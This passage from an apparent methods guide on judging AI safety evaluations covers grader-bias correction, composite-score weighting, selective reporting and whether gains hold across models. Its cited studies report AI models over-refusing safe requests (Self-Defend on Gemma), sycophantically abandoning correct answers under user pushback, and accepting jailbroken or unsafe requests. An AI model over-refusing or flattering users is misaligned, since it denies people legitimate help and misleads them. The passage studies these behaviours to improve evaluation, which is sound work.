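Here $\bar{h}$ is the failure rate in the labelled sample, as judged by people. The two $\bar{g}$ terms are the grader's failure rates on the large set and on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the grader agrees well with people. If the labelled sample contains unusually few failures, the term in brackets makes up for part of the shortfall.

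To compare the methods, suppose that the grader alone scores 1,000 responses in each arm of the invented example, and that people and the grader both score another 200. The responses are independent and the layer has no effect.

| Method | Expected gain from the layer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 8 points | 1.8 points |
| People alone, 200 labels per arm | 0 | 4.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction, separate rates for each arm | 0 | 4.8 |
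| Prediction-powered inference | 0 | 3.1 |

Using the grader alone gives the most precise estimate, but that estimate is wrong. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the grader, because it uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates, not to estimate failures directly. Prediction-powered inference makes 200 labels per arm about as precise as 340, which is a useful gain but far short of the 1,200 a vendor might think it has. The gain is smaller in Arawjo's own example, where combining 30 labels with 300 scores from a moderately good grader is equivalent to adding about 17 labels.

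A grader's scores need the correction even when they agree well with people's scores. Arawjo tested this with 860 real essays on four topics, which trained raters had scored about equally. The average score of six language models agreed well with the human scores (weighted kappa 0.66). But the models scored one topic 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale and another 0.06 too low, and a standard test on their scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). After correction by prediction-powered inference with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a difference only 5% of the time, which is the expected rate when there is essentially no difference.

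The same applies to the invented vendor's composite score. If its grader gives cautious wording three extra points for the same content, model A's entire three-point gain comes from the grader. The vendor could check this by having people score responses from both arms and comparing the grader's average error with and without the layer. It could also take responses already labelled by people, rewrite them in the layer's tone without changing what they reveal, and see whether the grader's verdicts change. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety graders in a similar way by varying the style of the responses.

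Some methods make stronger assumptions to get more accurate estimates from few human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate together with the grader's TPR and FPR, and restricts TPR and FPR to ranges that the human labels make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that didn't divide the data into groups. A version that handled responses separately according to the grader's confidence achieved a reduction of up to about 30%. The estimates may be biased if the true TPR or FPR lies outside its assumed range.

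All of these corrections depend on the human labels being right. If qualified people disagree about whether a reply is harmful, there is no agreed rate of harmful replies to estimate, and the vendor needs to define harm more clearly before collecting more labels.

### Using several graders

A vendor can reduce its dependence on one grader by using several. Having every grader score every response multiplies the number of verdicts needed, so Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the graders, with each scoring an equal share. This takes no more verdicts than using one grader, and the equal shares keep any grader's average strictness or leniency from shifting the result away from the full panel's. On MT-Bench, with five verdicts per question, a single grader named a different winner from the full panel in 51% of simulated repeats, compared with 20% under rotation. In a safety-layer test, each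 grader should score the same scenarios in both arms, or differences between graders could be mistaken for an effect of the layer.

Messing estimates that using three graders and three versions of the grading prompt would cut the standard error on the AILuminate responses by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. For a small test, nine times the cost may still be cheap compared with human labelling.

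Extra graders can't correct a mistake that they all make. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) collected three verdicts per response from one grader by rewording its instructions, and warns that the three versions may share systematic errors. Graders from different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes, but they may all have learned to treat polite, hedged replies as safe, an error that only the human labels would reveal.

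## Composite scores and the choice of what to report

Even with a perfect grader, the invented vendor would still have four sub-scores for each model and a headline that reports one number. To produce that number, the vendor has to choose measures, put them on a common scale, weight them and average them, and it also has to decide which results to publish. Each of these choices can change the headline even when the models' replies stay the same.

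### How model C gains eight points

Suppose model C's four sub-scores changed as follows when the invented vendor added its layer. The other columns give four possible sets of weights, and the last row shows how much the composite changes under each set.

| Sub-score | Change with the layer | Vendor's weights | Equal weights | More weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
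| Refusing harmful requests | +20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Protecting privacy | +5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Honesty | −5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | −20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Composite** | | **+8** | **0** | **−4** | **+11** |

Written as a formula, the change is

$$20w_1 + 5w_2 - 5w_3 - 20w_4$$

so the vendor could get any result from −20 to +20 by choosing suitable weights. If privacy and honesty have equal weight, the layer shows a gain whenever refusal counts for more than helpfulness. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, half would show a gain, but only about 12% would show one of 8 points or more.

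No set of weights is right for every buyer. The vendor's weights might suit a service whose users often make dangerous requests, but the layer would probably make the product worse for a company that mostly answers harmless questions. Leaving helpfulness out of the score gives the largest gain, and the vendor could defend that choice by saying helpfulness isn't part of safety.

Similar trade-offs occur in real data. When Gringras ran Llama 4 through the map-reduce scaffold, the model's overall score across four benchmarks rose by 0.9 percentage points. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, but its resistance to sycophancy rose by 18.8 points.

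The weights also affect how noisy the composite is. If sub-score $j$ comes from $n_j$ separate test items whose scores have variance $\sigma_j^2$, the composite's variance is

$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}{n_j}$$

and a sub-score with few items can contribute most of it. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, give an example with two equally weighted capability tests. GSM8K, a mathematics test, had 8.6% of the questions but produced about 91% of the variance, because the other test was more than ten times as long. If only two of the vendor's eight scenarios are harmless requests, a buyer who gives helpfulness more weight may get a more relevant composite but a less precise one.

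### Averages with most tests near the ceiling

HELM Safety, a group of five public tests run at Stanford University, reports a plain average of the test scores. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, retrieved the HELM Safety results in November 2025. It also collected results from AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, which covers a broader range of risks. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

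| Model | HarmBench | Mean of the other four tests | HELM Safety average | AIR-Bench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Grok 4 averaged 0.84 despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, because its other four scores were between 0.92 and 0.97. A buyer who saw only the average would have little reason to suspect the low score. The same model averaged 0.40 on AIR-Bench.

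The ranking of the models is much less misleading than their average scores. HarmBench has a nominal weight of one fifth, but it accounts for about 82% of the variation in the averages because the models barely differ on the other tests. The averages therefore rank the models almost as HarmBench does, and AIR-Bench gives a matching order. The four easy tests mainly raise every model's average. A vendor could also raise its average by adding tests that almost every model passes, although this would shrink any gain it reported for a safety layer.

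Reporting the lowest score next to the average would be simpler and more informative than changing the averaging rule. The geometric mean, which multiplies $k$ scores and takes the $k$th root, penalizes a low score more than the ordinary average does, but it falls sharply only when a score is close to zero. For Grok 4 it is still 0.80.

### Scores that depend on the other models

Some composites first rescale each measure according to the models in the test. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models on harmful requests, with and without published jailbreak prompts. An appendix combines four measures, for all of which lower is better. They are the attack success rate with jailbreaks, the share of replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly complied, the increase in success that jailbreaks caused, and the gap between two categories of harm. Each value $x$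 becomes

$$s = 100 \times \frac{x_{\text{worst}} - x}{x_{\text{worst}} - x_{\text{best}}}$$

and the composite is the geometric mean of the four results. The best model on each measure gets 100, however poor it is in absolute terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best on all four and has a composite of 100, although jailbreaks worked on it 9.4% of the time.

A model's score can also change when other models enter or leave the test. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, scores about 78. If Pal had left out the other five small models, Phi would have had the highest share of unclear replies. It would then have scored zero on that measure and zero on the composite, even though its own replies would have been the same. Scaling each measure against fixed limits chosen before the test avoids this problem.

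Pal also points out that the composite counts attack success twice. Across the twelve models, the increase in attack success caused by jailbreaks correlates at 0.996 with the success rate under jailbreaks, so two of the four measures carry nearly the same information. Even with equal weights, the invented vendor could exploit double counting by adding a fifth sub-score for resisting jailbreaks. If that score also rose by 20 points, model C's gain would go from 0 to +4. Pal offers the composite only as a description of each model's profile.

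### Why critical failures need their own figure

Most composite scores are compensatory, meaning that good results offset bad ones. A SimpleAudit score can therefore be 87.5 even when one of eight scenarios ends in catastrophe. SimpleAudit's formula also treats every step between grades as equal, so turning a catastrophe into a serious failure raises the score no more than improving an already good reply by one grade.

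Gautam and colleagues report the rate of critical failures separately. In their comparison for a Norwegian public agency, which model was safer depended on the category of scenario and on the risk measure. They conclude that testers should report the scores, differences, critical failure rates and uncertainty together rather than reduce them to a ranking.

### How reliable a composite is

Gringras estimated how far a composite safety score depends on the particular tests behind it. The measure is the generalizability coefficient, which for a composite averaged over $n_B$ benchmarks and $n_S$ software set-ups is

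$$G = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MB}^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MS}^2}{n_S} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MBS}^2}{n_B n_S}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of the models' true average scores over all benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind. The other variances measure how much the gaps between models change from one benchmark to another ($MB$), from one set-up to another ($MS$), and between combinations of the two, including leftover noise ($MBS$). If $G$ is near 1, a new selection of benchmarks and set-ups would give much the same differences between models, whereas a value near 0 means the observed differences mostly depend on which benchmarks and set-ups were chosen.

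Gringras estimated $G$ at 0.251 using five models, four benchmarks and four set-ups. At that value, the models' true averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the error from the choice of tests has one of about 4.5 points. Most of this error comes from the benchmarks, because models that do well on one often do less well on another. Gringras projects that $G$ would rise to only 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight set-ups.

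The 95% interval for $G$ runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the data are compatible with both an unreliable composite and a very reliable one. The interval is this wide mainly because five models are too few to estimate the variance between models. Other reasonable analyses gave 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include a sixth model, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions, and all of their intervals included zero. Gringras concludes that a single composite isn't a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, which is fair given how uncertain its reliability is.

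This coefficient applies to comparisons between models. The hypothetical vendor needs to know whether its layer would still show a gain under different measures. It could calculate a similar coefficient for the gains, but with only five models, that estimate would probably be just as uncertain.

### When the weights hardly matter

Different composite-score weights produced almost the same ranking in each of two recent benchmarks. In *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026), seven AI models ran a simulated clothing shop. The composite score weighted business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, only two closely matched models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. With business results alone, the order didn't change.

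*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could complete psychology experiments in a web browser and behave as people do. The models ranked in the same order under four sets of weights for the composite score, but whether incomplete sessions were counted mattered more. One model came last with an average of 26.4 over all 100 of its sessions, but third with 48.3 over the 41 that had enough data to analyse. A vendor must also decide whether to count a test when the model returns an error or a reply that the grader can't read.

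The rankings were stable because models that did well on one component mostly did well on the others. If one option is at least as good as another on every sub-score, no set of weights can rank it lower. When a safety layer passes this check, there is no need to justify the weights. Model C fails it because two sub-scores rose and two fell. Neither benchmark measures safety, where models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too.

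Changing the weights can change a model's score even when the ranking stays the same. The leading model in StoreBench scored 0.700, 0.748 or 0.614 depending on the weights. The invented vendor's headline figure is a size rather than a rank, so it could change in the same way.

Vendors still have good practical reasons to report a single number. A buyer has to accept or reject the product, which means weighing the sub-scores against each other, and published weights at least make that trade-off visible. Fixing one main measure in advance also leaves the vendor less room to pick a flattering result afterwards. Fernandez and colleagues use their composite as a convenient summary and treat the breakdown as the main result. A vendor that did the same would let each buyer apply different weights.

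### Choosing after seeing the results

A vendor can compute every figure correctly and still mislead readers by publishing only the favourable ones. Suppose the layer has no effect and the vendor examines $k$ independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain by accident. The chance of at least one false gain is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

If the vendor doesn't test for significance and counts any positive difference as a gain, 0.5 takes the place of 0.05.

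| Measures examined | At least one significant gain | At least one positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | 19% | 94% |
| 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 64% | over 99.9% |

Four sub-scores on five models make 20 comparisons. These share scenarios and a grader, so they aren't independent, and the chance of at least one false gain is lower than it would be if they were. The vendor can guard against false gains with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. The correction works whether or not the comparisons are correlated, but readers can't apply it if they don't know how many the vendor made.

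The same reasoning weakens the claim about critical failures. The invented vendor gives that count only for model C. If all five models had a critical failure rate of 5%, and the responses were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one model had no critical failures in its 24 responses. The vendor could then have reported that model's count and left out the others.

Trying several versions of the product has a similar effect. Suppose the vendor tests ten versions of its layer on model C, none of which does anything, and compares each with the same set of runs without a layer. With three runs per version and a run-to-run standard deviation of 10.4 points, the higher noise figure used earlier, the best version would on average show a gain of about 9 points, which is more than the 8 points in the headline.

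Deciding when to stop collecting data based on the results also raises the false positive rate. If a vendor tests for a difference after each of ten equal batches of data and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level, it will find a difference about 19% of the time when none exists.

The best-known case of selection is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, which would imply that the model wins roughly 64% of votes against an equally good one. Experiments on the site confirmed that submitting several variants could raise the best score even when the models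 were identical.

In September 2026, Yang and Chen followed this up by asking how many hidden variants a vendor could test before a published lead stopped being significant. They note that Meta had tested 27 variants before one release. Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra tries help less than independent ones would. Depending on how similar they are, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent tries. A lead would then have to be about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors, instead of the usual 1.6, to count as significant.

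They also examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three were statistically significant, even before correcting for selection. Hidden variants are therefore a secondary problem for most of these claims, because the test couldn't distinguish the two models. Model C's gain is also too small to distinguish from noise, at less than one standard error under the higher noise figure.

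Readers can make a rough version of this calculation for any vendor's claim. If the published result has a p-value of $p$, it stays below the 5% threshold after at most

$$k = \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln(1-p)}$$

independent tries. A result with $p = 0.01$ can withstand about five, and one with $p = 0.001$ about 51. The formula doesn't estimate how many measures or versions the vendor really tried, but it shows how much a claim depends on the answer.

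### Pre-registration and specification curves

Pre-registration makes selective reporting easier to detect, because readers can check the report against the published plan. For a safety layer, the plan should specify the models, scenarios, number of runs, sub-scores, weights and how to handle unreadable replies. Gringras describes pre-registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

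The plan for Gringras's own study made four predictions about individual benchmarks, and the paper reports that only one held up. The paper also lists changes to the plan, including a different statistical model, an additional AI model and an output limit accidentally set to the wrong value. Readers can therefore judge whether any of these might have favoured a particular result.

A plan can also commit the tester to a poor measure. Gringras first registered a set of questions as a test of sycophancy, but they turned out to ask for facts about AI, so an addendum had to replace them. Following the original plan would have produced a precise result that did not measure sycophancy.

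Pre-registration is also easier to evade here than in medicine. A clinical trial takes years, but a vendor can run eight scenarios in an afternoon, keep the results private, and then register whichever measures looked best. It could also register several plans and publish only one. Testing on new scenarios, written by someone else after registration, would help because measures that looked good by luck would be less likely to do so again.

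When an analysis depends on choices that have no single right answer, a tester can build a specification curve by repeating the analysis under every combination of the reasonable choices they list and publishing all the results. Gringras's main curve covered 18 combinations of benchmark sets, model sets and two ways of handling unreadable answers. The map-reduce scaffold significantly lowered measured safety in all 18.

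A broader, exploratory curve covered 384 combinations of nine choices, and 256 of them included map-reduce. Map-reduce significantly reduced safety in 233 of these, and only seven showed no reduction, significant or not. Someone who wanted to defend map-reduce could have published one of those seven, and a reader without the full curve wouldn't have known how unusual it was.

The main analysis and the exploratory curve gave conflicting results for the multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer. The main analysis found a small but significant loss of safety, 0.8 percentage points, while 74.2% of the combinations in the curve showed a significant improvement. Gringras could have published either result alone under a confident headline.

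All the combinations in a curve use the same data, so 233 significant results are far from 233 independent confirmations. A curve also covers only the choices the tester includes. Gringras listed 29 choices in advance, and the two curves together covered only some of them.

A specification curve also cannot reveal an error that affects every combination. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring program was supposed to find the letter of the chosen answer, but it sometimes read the pronoun "I" as that letter. This produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks, which fell to 15 points after a correction. The curve had not revealed the error, and Gringras found it by reading the raw replies.

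Buyers can do most of the work of testing composite weights themselves. If the invented vendor published just 20 numbers (the changes in four sub-scores for each of five models), anyone with a spreadsheet could see which weights produce a gain.

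## What agreement across several models shows

In the invented report's headline, the vendor claims "consistent safety gains across five leading models". Even if a buyer accepts the vendor's weights and the five published gains (+3, +16, +8, +1 and +12), whether those gains are consistent depends on what "consistent" means.

| Meaning of "consistent" | Evidence it needs | The invented report |
|---|---|---|
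| Same direction in every tested model | Every measured gain is above zero | Yes |
| Similar size | Gains that differ by less than a margin fixed in advance | Not shown; the gains run from 1 to 16 |
| Statistical support in each model | A separate interval above zero for each model | Not shown; the vendor published no intervals |
| A gain in models nobody has tested | A prediction interval above zero | No |

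The weakest of these claims is that results point in the same direction across models, and researchers who call an improvement consistent often mean only that. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025), which proposes strengthening safety through a model's internal representations, reports that the method "consistently improves" safety, but that the strength of the effect varies between models. *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness* (2025) likewise reports better resistance to malicious instructions across seven models, with results that vary by model and dataset. It is fair to use "consistently" this way, but a customer who runs only one model needs to know the gain in that model.

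### The chance of five positive results

If the layer did nothing, each measured gain would be as likely to fall below zero as above it. The chance of five positive results would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3.1\%$$

This is the sign test, which uses the same coin-toss calculation as the exact McNemar test. Counting both directions doubles the probability to 1/16, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% threshold, as it was for five improvements among the eight scenarios.

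The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so model D's 1 point counts as much as model B's 16. It also assumes that the five results are independent, which they aren't.

### The average gain and the sixth model

The mean of the five gains is 8. Their distances from it are −5, +8, 0, −7 and +4, and the squares of those distances add up to 154. Dividing by four (one less than the number of models) gives a variance of 38.5 and a standard deviation of 6.2. With five results, the multiplier for a 95% interval comes from the t distribution and is 2.776, so the interval for the average gain is

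$$8 \pm 2.776 \times \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.3 \text{ to } 15.7$$

The interval only just excludes zero. If model D had lost one point instead of gaining one, it would run from −0.8 to 16.0.

It is also an interval for the average over many models, which few customers care about. Someone who uses a sixth model wants to know what the vendor's test would show for that model. The 95% prediction interval is

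$$8 \pm 2.776 \times 6.2 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx -11 \text{ to } +27$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for how much the sixth model may differ from the average, and the 1/5 accounts for uncertainty in the average. On these assumptions, the sixth model's measured gain has about a 15% chance of being negative.

Testing more models reduces only the uncertainty in the average. With 100 models and the same mean and spread, the interval for the average would narrow to between 6.8 and 9.2, but the prediction interval would still run from about −4 to +20. A vendor could then be almost certain that its layer helps on average but still be unable to promise that it would help the next customer's model.

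Both calculations assume that gains follow a normal distribution and that the five models were drawn at random from the same population as the sixth. The second assumption is doubtful, because vendors pick well-known models and usually develop their product on some of them.

### Separating real differences from noise

The gains differ partly because the layer suits some models better than others and partly because every measurement is noisy. A random-effects meta-analysis, a method that medical researchers use to combine trials, tries to separate the two. It writes each measured gain as

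$$\hat{\delta}_m = \mu + u_m + e_m$$

where $\mu$ is the average true gain, $u_m$ is the amount by which model $m$'s true gain departs from it, and $e_m$ is noise. If $u_m$ has variance $\omega^2$ and the noise has variance $v$, the measured gains should have a variance of about $\omega^2 + v$. The analyst estimates $v$ from repeated runs, subtracts it from the observed variance, and attributes the remainder to real differences between models. If noise alone would scatter the gains by six points and they do scatter by six points, there is no evidence that the models differ.

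The invented vendor didn't publish the standard error of each gain. The earlier estimates, taken from other tests, range from 3.0 to 8.5 points, and the result depends heavily on which value is right.

| Assumed standard error of each gain | Estimated true standard deviation between models | 95% range for that standard deviation | 95% prediction interval for a sixth model's true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
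| 3.0 | 5.4 | 2.2 to 17.6 | −9 to +25 |
| 5.1 | 3.5 | 0 to 17.1 | −4 to +20 |
| 8.5 | 0 | 0 to 15.7 | 0 to +16 |

With the highest noise figure, noise alone would produce a variance of 72, well above the observed 38.5, so the estimate of the true spread is zero. The resulting prediction interval looks reassuring, but it is calculated as if that estimate were exact. Five models are too few to measure how much models differ, and the results are also consistent with a true standard deviation of nearly 16 points.

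The method also gives a better estimate for each model by pulling its result towards the mean. With a standard error of 5.1, about 31% of the observed variance comes from real differences, so the analyst keeps 31% of each model's distance from the mean. Model D's estimated gain rises from 1 point to 5.8, and model B's falls from 16 to 10.5. This adjustment is reasonable if nothing else distinguishes the models, but it would be a mistake if the vendor knew, for example, that model D ignores long system prompts.

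### Errors that all five results share

All five gains come from the same eight scenarios, the same grader and the same wording of the layer. Suppose the grader gives cautious phrasing three extra points for the same content, as in the earlier example. Without that bonus the gains would be 0, +13, +5, −2 and +9. Only three would be positive, and the interval for the average would run from −2.7 to 12.7.

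No calculation on the published gains could reveal this error. Adding three points to every gain leaves their spread unchanged, and the spread determines the uncertainty in both the interval for the average and the random-effects analysis. Running the two arms in different weeks can cause the same kind of error if the grader's provider updates it in between.

Shared error also undermines the sign test. Suppose the layer does nothing, and each measured gain is the sum of a shared error $b$ and a separate error $x_m$, all drawn from the same symmetric distribution. Any two gains then have a correlation of 0.5. All five gains are positive only if $b$ is larger than each of the five values $-x_m$. Since these six values have the same distribution, the chance that $b$ is the largest is 1/6. If the gains were independent, the chance that all five were positive would be 1/32.

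Models from different vendors are also not fully independent of one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Under the design-effect formula used earlier for repeated runs, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

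Some of this occurs because some models are built from others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so results from five leading models may be an especially poor substitute for five independent tests.

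These correlations are between models' wrong answers, not between their gains from a safety layer. Subtracting one arm's score from the other's removes any error that affects both equally, so the correlation between gains could be much lower, though it could also be high if the scenarios happen to suit the layer. One set of scenarios and one grader are not enough to estimate it.

The same prompts can also affect models differently. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared plain translations of attack prompts with versions adapted to the local culture. On HarmBench, the adapted prompts succeeded less often against five of seven leading models, but more often against Apertus-8B, for example. A single choice of wording can therefore create differences between models as well as hide them.

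### Interventions that help some models and harm others

In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied eleven published defences to six small open models and measured how often each model accepted an unsafe request. Two of the defences, PriorityGoal and Self-Defend, had very different patterns of results. PriorityGoal adds safety instructions to the prompt, and Self-Defend makes the model examine a request before answering it.

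| Unsafe requests accepted | DeepSeek | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.1% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| PriorityGoal | 7.5% | 11.5% | 25.6% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 18.6% |
| Self-Defend | 8.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

PriorityGoal lowers the average acceptance rate by five points, although Llama's rate more than triples. The increases for Gemma and Qwen are small enough to be chance, but Llama's isn't. A vendor that had tested only DeepSeek, Mistral and Phi could have reported reductions of 11, 17 and 24 points and called them consistent.

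Self-Defend helps all six models, but it also increases over-refusal. Gemma with Self-Defend outright refused more than half of a set of safe requests with alarming wording.

The same small change to a prompt can have opposite effects on different models. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the models to treat the exchange as if they were evaluating a third party. On one question set, this cut the rate by 11.3 points for Qwen, raised it by 13.5 points for Llama and barely changed it for GPT-5.4 mini, so the average change was less than one point.

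Gringras found an even larger split with the map-reduce scaffold. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, the 18.8-point gain mentioned earlier. The other three models' shares changed by −4.2, +1.2 and +3.3 points. The pooled change was +0.4 points and not significant, so a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the scaffold has no effect on sycophancy. The prediction formula, applied to these five changes, gives an interval from about −39 to +40 points for a sixth model.

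The models almost certainly responded differently to the scaffolds on these questions ($p < 10^{-32}$ in a test for differences between models). The reason is less certain. Llama 4 started lowest and had the most room to improve, while Opus 4.6 started highest. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, Gringras found that higher starting scores went with larger losses, but the correlation was modest (−0.41). Noise alone would produce some of this correlation, because an accidentally high starting score makes the later change look worse.

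Agreement between models can also fail to carry over to another language. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many of them had safety instructions. Giving the instructions to more agents reduced a composite index of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. In a larger study of 16 languages, the instructions helped as expected in eight and had no effect or did harm in the other eight.

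Fukui then repeated the comparison on three model families. The English benefit appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. A vendor that tested only in English could have reported that all three families agreed and had no warning of the problem in Japanese. The Japanese result in the first study was fairly weak ($p = 0.038$), and it concerns group behaviour on an index that Fukui designed, so it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots become less safe in Japanese when given safety instructions.

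### Ceilings, settings and the choice of models

A model already near the top of the scale can't gain much. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 both on English prompts and on prompts in four languages. Language may make no difference to these models, or the test may be too easy to detect a difference. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which tests a prompting method for ethical reasoning, attributes the lack of change in leading models' sycophancy scores to a saturated test, not a failure of the method. That may be right, but a saturated test can't provide evidence that the method works either.

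Model D's one-point gain could have the same cause. The layer removed half of the remaining shortfall if the model's composite was 98 without it, but only 2% if the composite was 50. The invented vendor published only the differences, so a buyer can't tell what the starting score was.

Whether gains look similar also depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or relative to each model's starting rate. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gave eight recent models a system prompt that told them to put accuracy first, then had a simulated user press them over ten-message conversations. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. These were the smallest and largest reductions of the eight in percentage points (24.3 and 57.0), but both are relative reductions of about 89%. A vendor should publish each model's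 starting rate so that readers can make both comparisons.

Testers often can't give every model the same settings. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test one defence on Gemma because that model doesn't accept system prompts. Gringras set the temperature to zero for five models but couldn't do so for GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Pro gave more unreadable answers when Gringras ran it in ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with tool use. On the multiple-choice tests, ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out. How testers treat unreadable answers can therefore change how many models appear to agree.

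Which models are included can matter as much. Without Opus 4.6, Gringras's estimate of the loss from map-reduce fell from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small losses from the other two scaffolds were no longer significant. In the invented report, leaving out model B would lower the average gain to 6 and widen its interval to between −1.9 and 13.9. Vendors should repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn, which needs no new test runs, and publish the results.

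### Pooling and equivalence margins

Pooling is appropriate when the results measure the same quantity and someone has a use for the average. A company that divides its traffic equally among the five models could reasonably use the invented vendor's mean of 8 points, if the gains are real. A company that sends 80% of its traffic to model D and 5% to each of the others would expect a gain of about 2.8 points. Either way, the report should give the separate results beside the pooled one.

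The pooled interval also has to allow for shared test items. Hu and colleagues gave six models the same 600 prompts but did not treat the 3,600 responses as independent observations. They recalculated the pooled results many times on random samples of prompts, keeping all six responses to a prompt together. This accounts for the shared prompts but not for the shared grader, which is partly why they describe the results as directional.

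Vendors may also want to claim that a layer does not affect something, such as helpfulness. A non-significant result doesn't establish that, because a small test rarely finds anything significant. The tester should choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then check that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

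Gringras pre-registered an equivalence margin of ±2 percentage points. The pooled 90% intervals were −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for the multi-agent scaffold, so both effects were statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard. However, individual models changed by −3.9 to +3.8 points under the multi-agent scaffold. The equivalence applied to the average, so a customer using one of those models could still see a change outside the margin.

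The invented vendor's test is too small to meet a two-point margin. With the higher noise figure, it would need about 460 runs per arm for an 80% chance of showing that the layer changes a model's composite by less than that, even if the true change were zero. It also can't show that two models benefit equally. The difference between model B's gain and model D's is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +39, so the true gains could be equal or far apart.

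### What agreement does add

In the *FIGS* test, the accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, and each model's interval with the prompt lay entirely below its interval without it. A quirk of one model or one company's training can't explain a drop in all eight. Pulipaka and colleagues used one grader throughout, but sycophancy rates stayed stable across three simulated users, which removes one shared source of error. The accuracy prompt also produced more cold or dismissive replies in all eight models, although the increase was statistically significant in only five.

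Agreement between models is also stronger evidence when the same test has detected disagreement. Pokharel and Agrawal found that two prompts asking for reasoning reduced sycophancy in all three models on both question sets, by 13 to 34 points. On the same questions, the third-person prompt had opposite effects on Llama and Qwen. Since adding a prompt didn't always reduce sycophancy, the benefit of the reasoning prompts is more believable.

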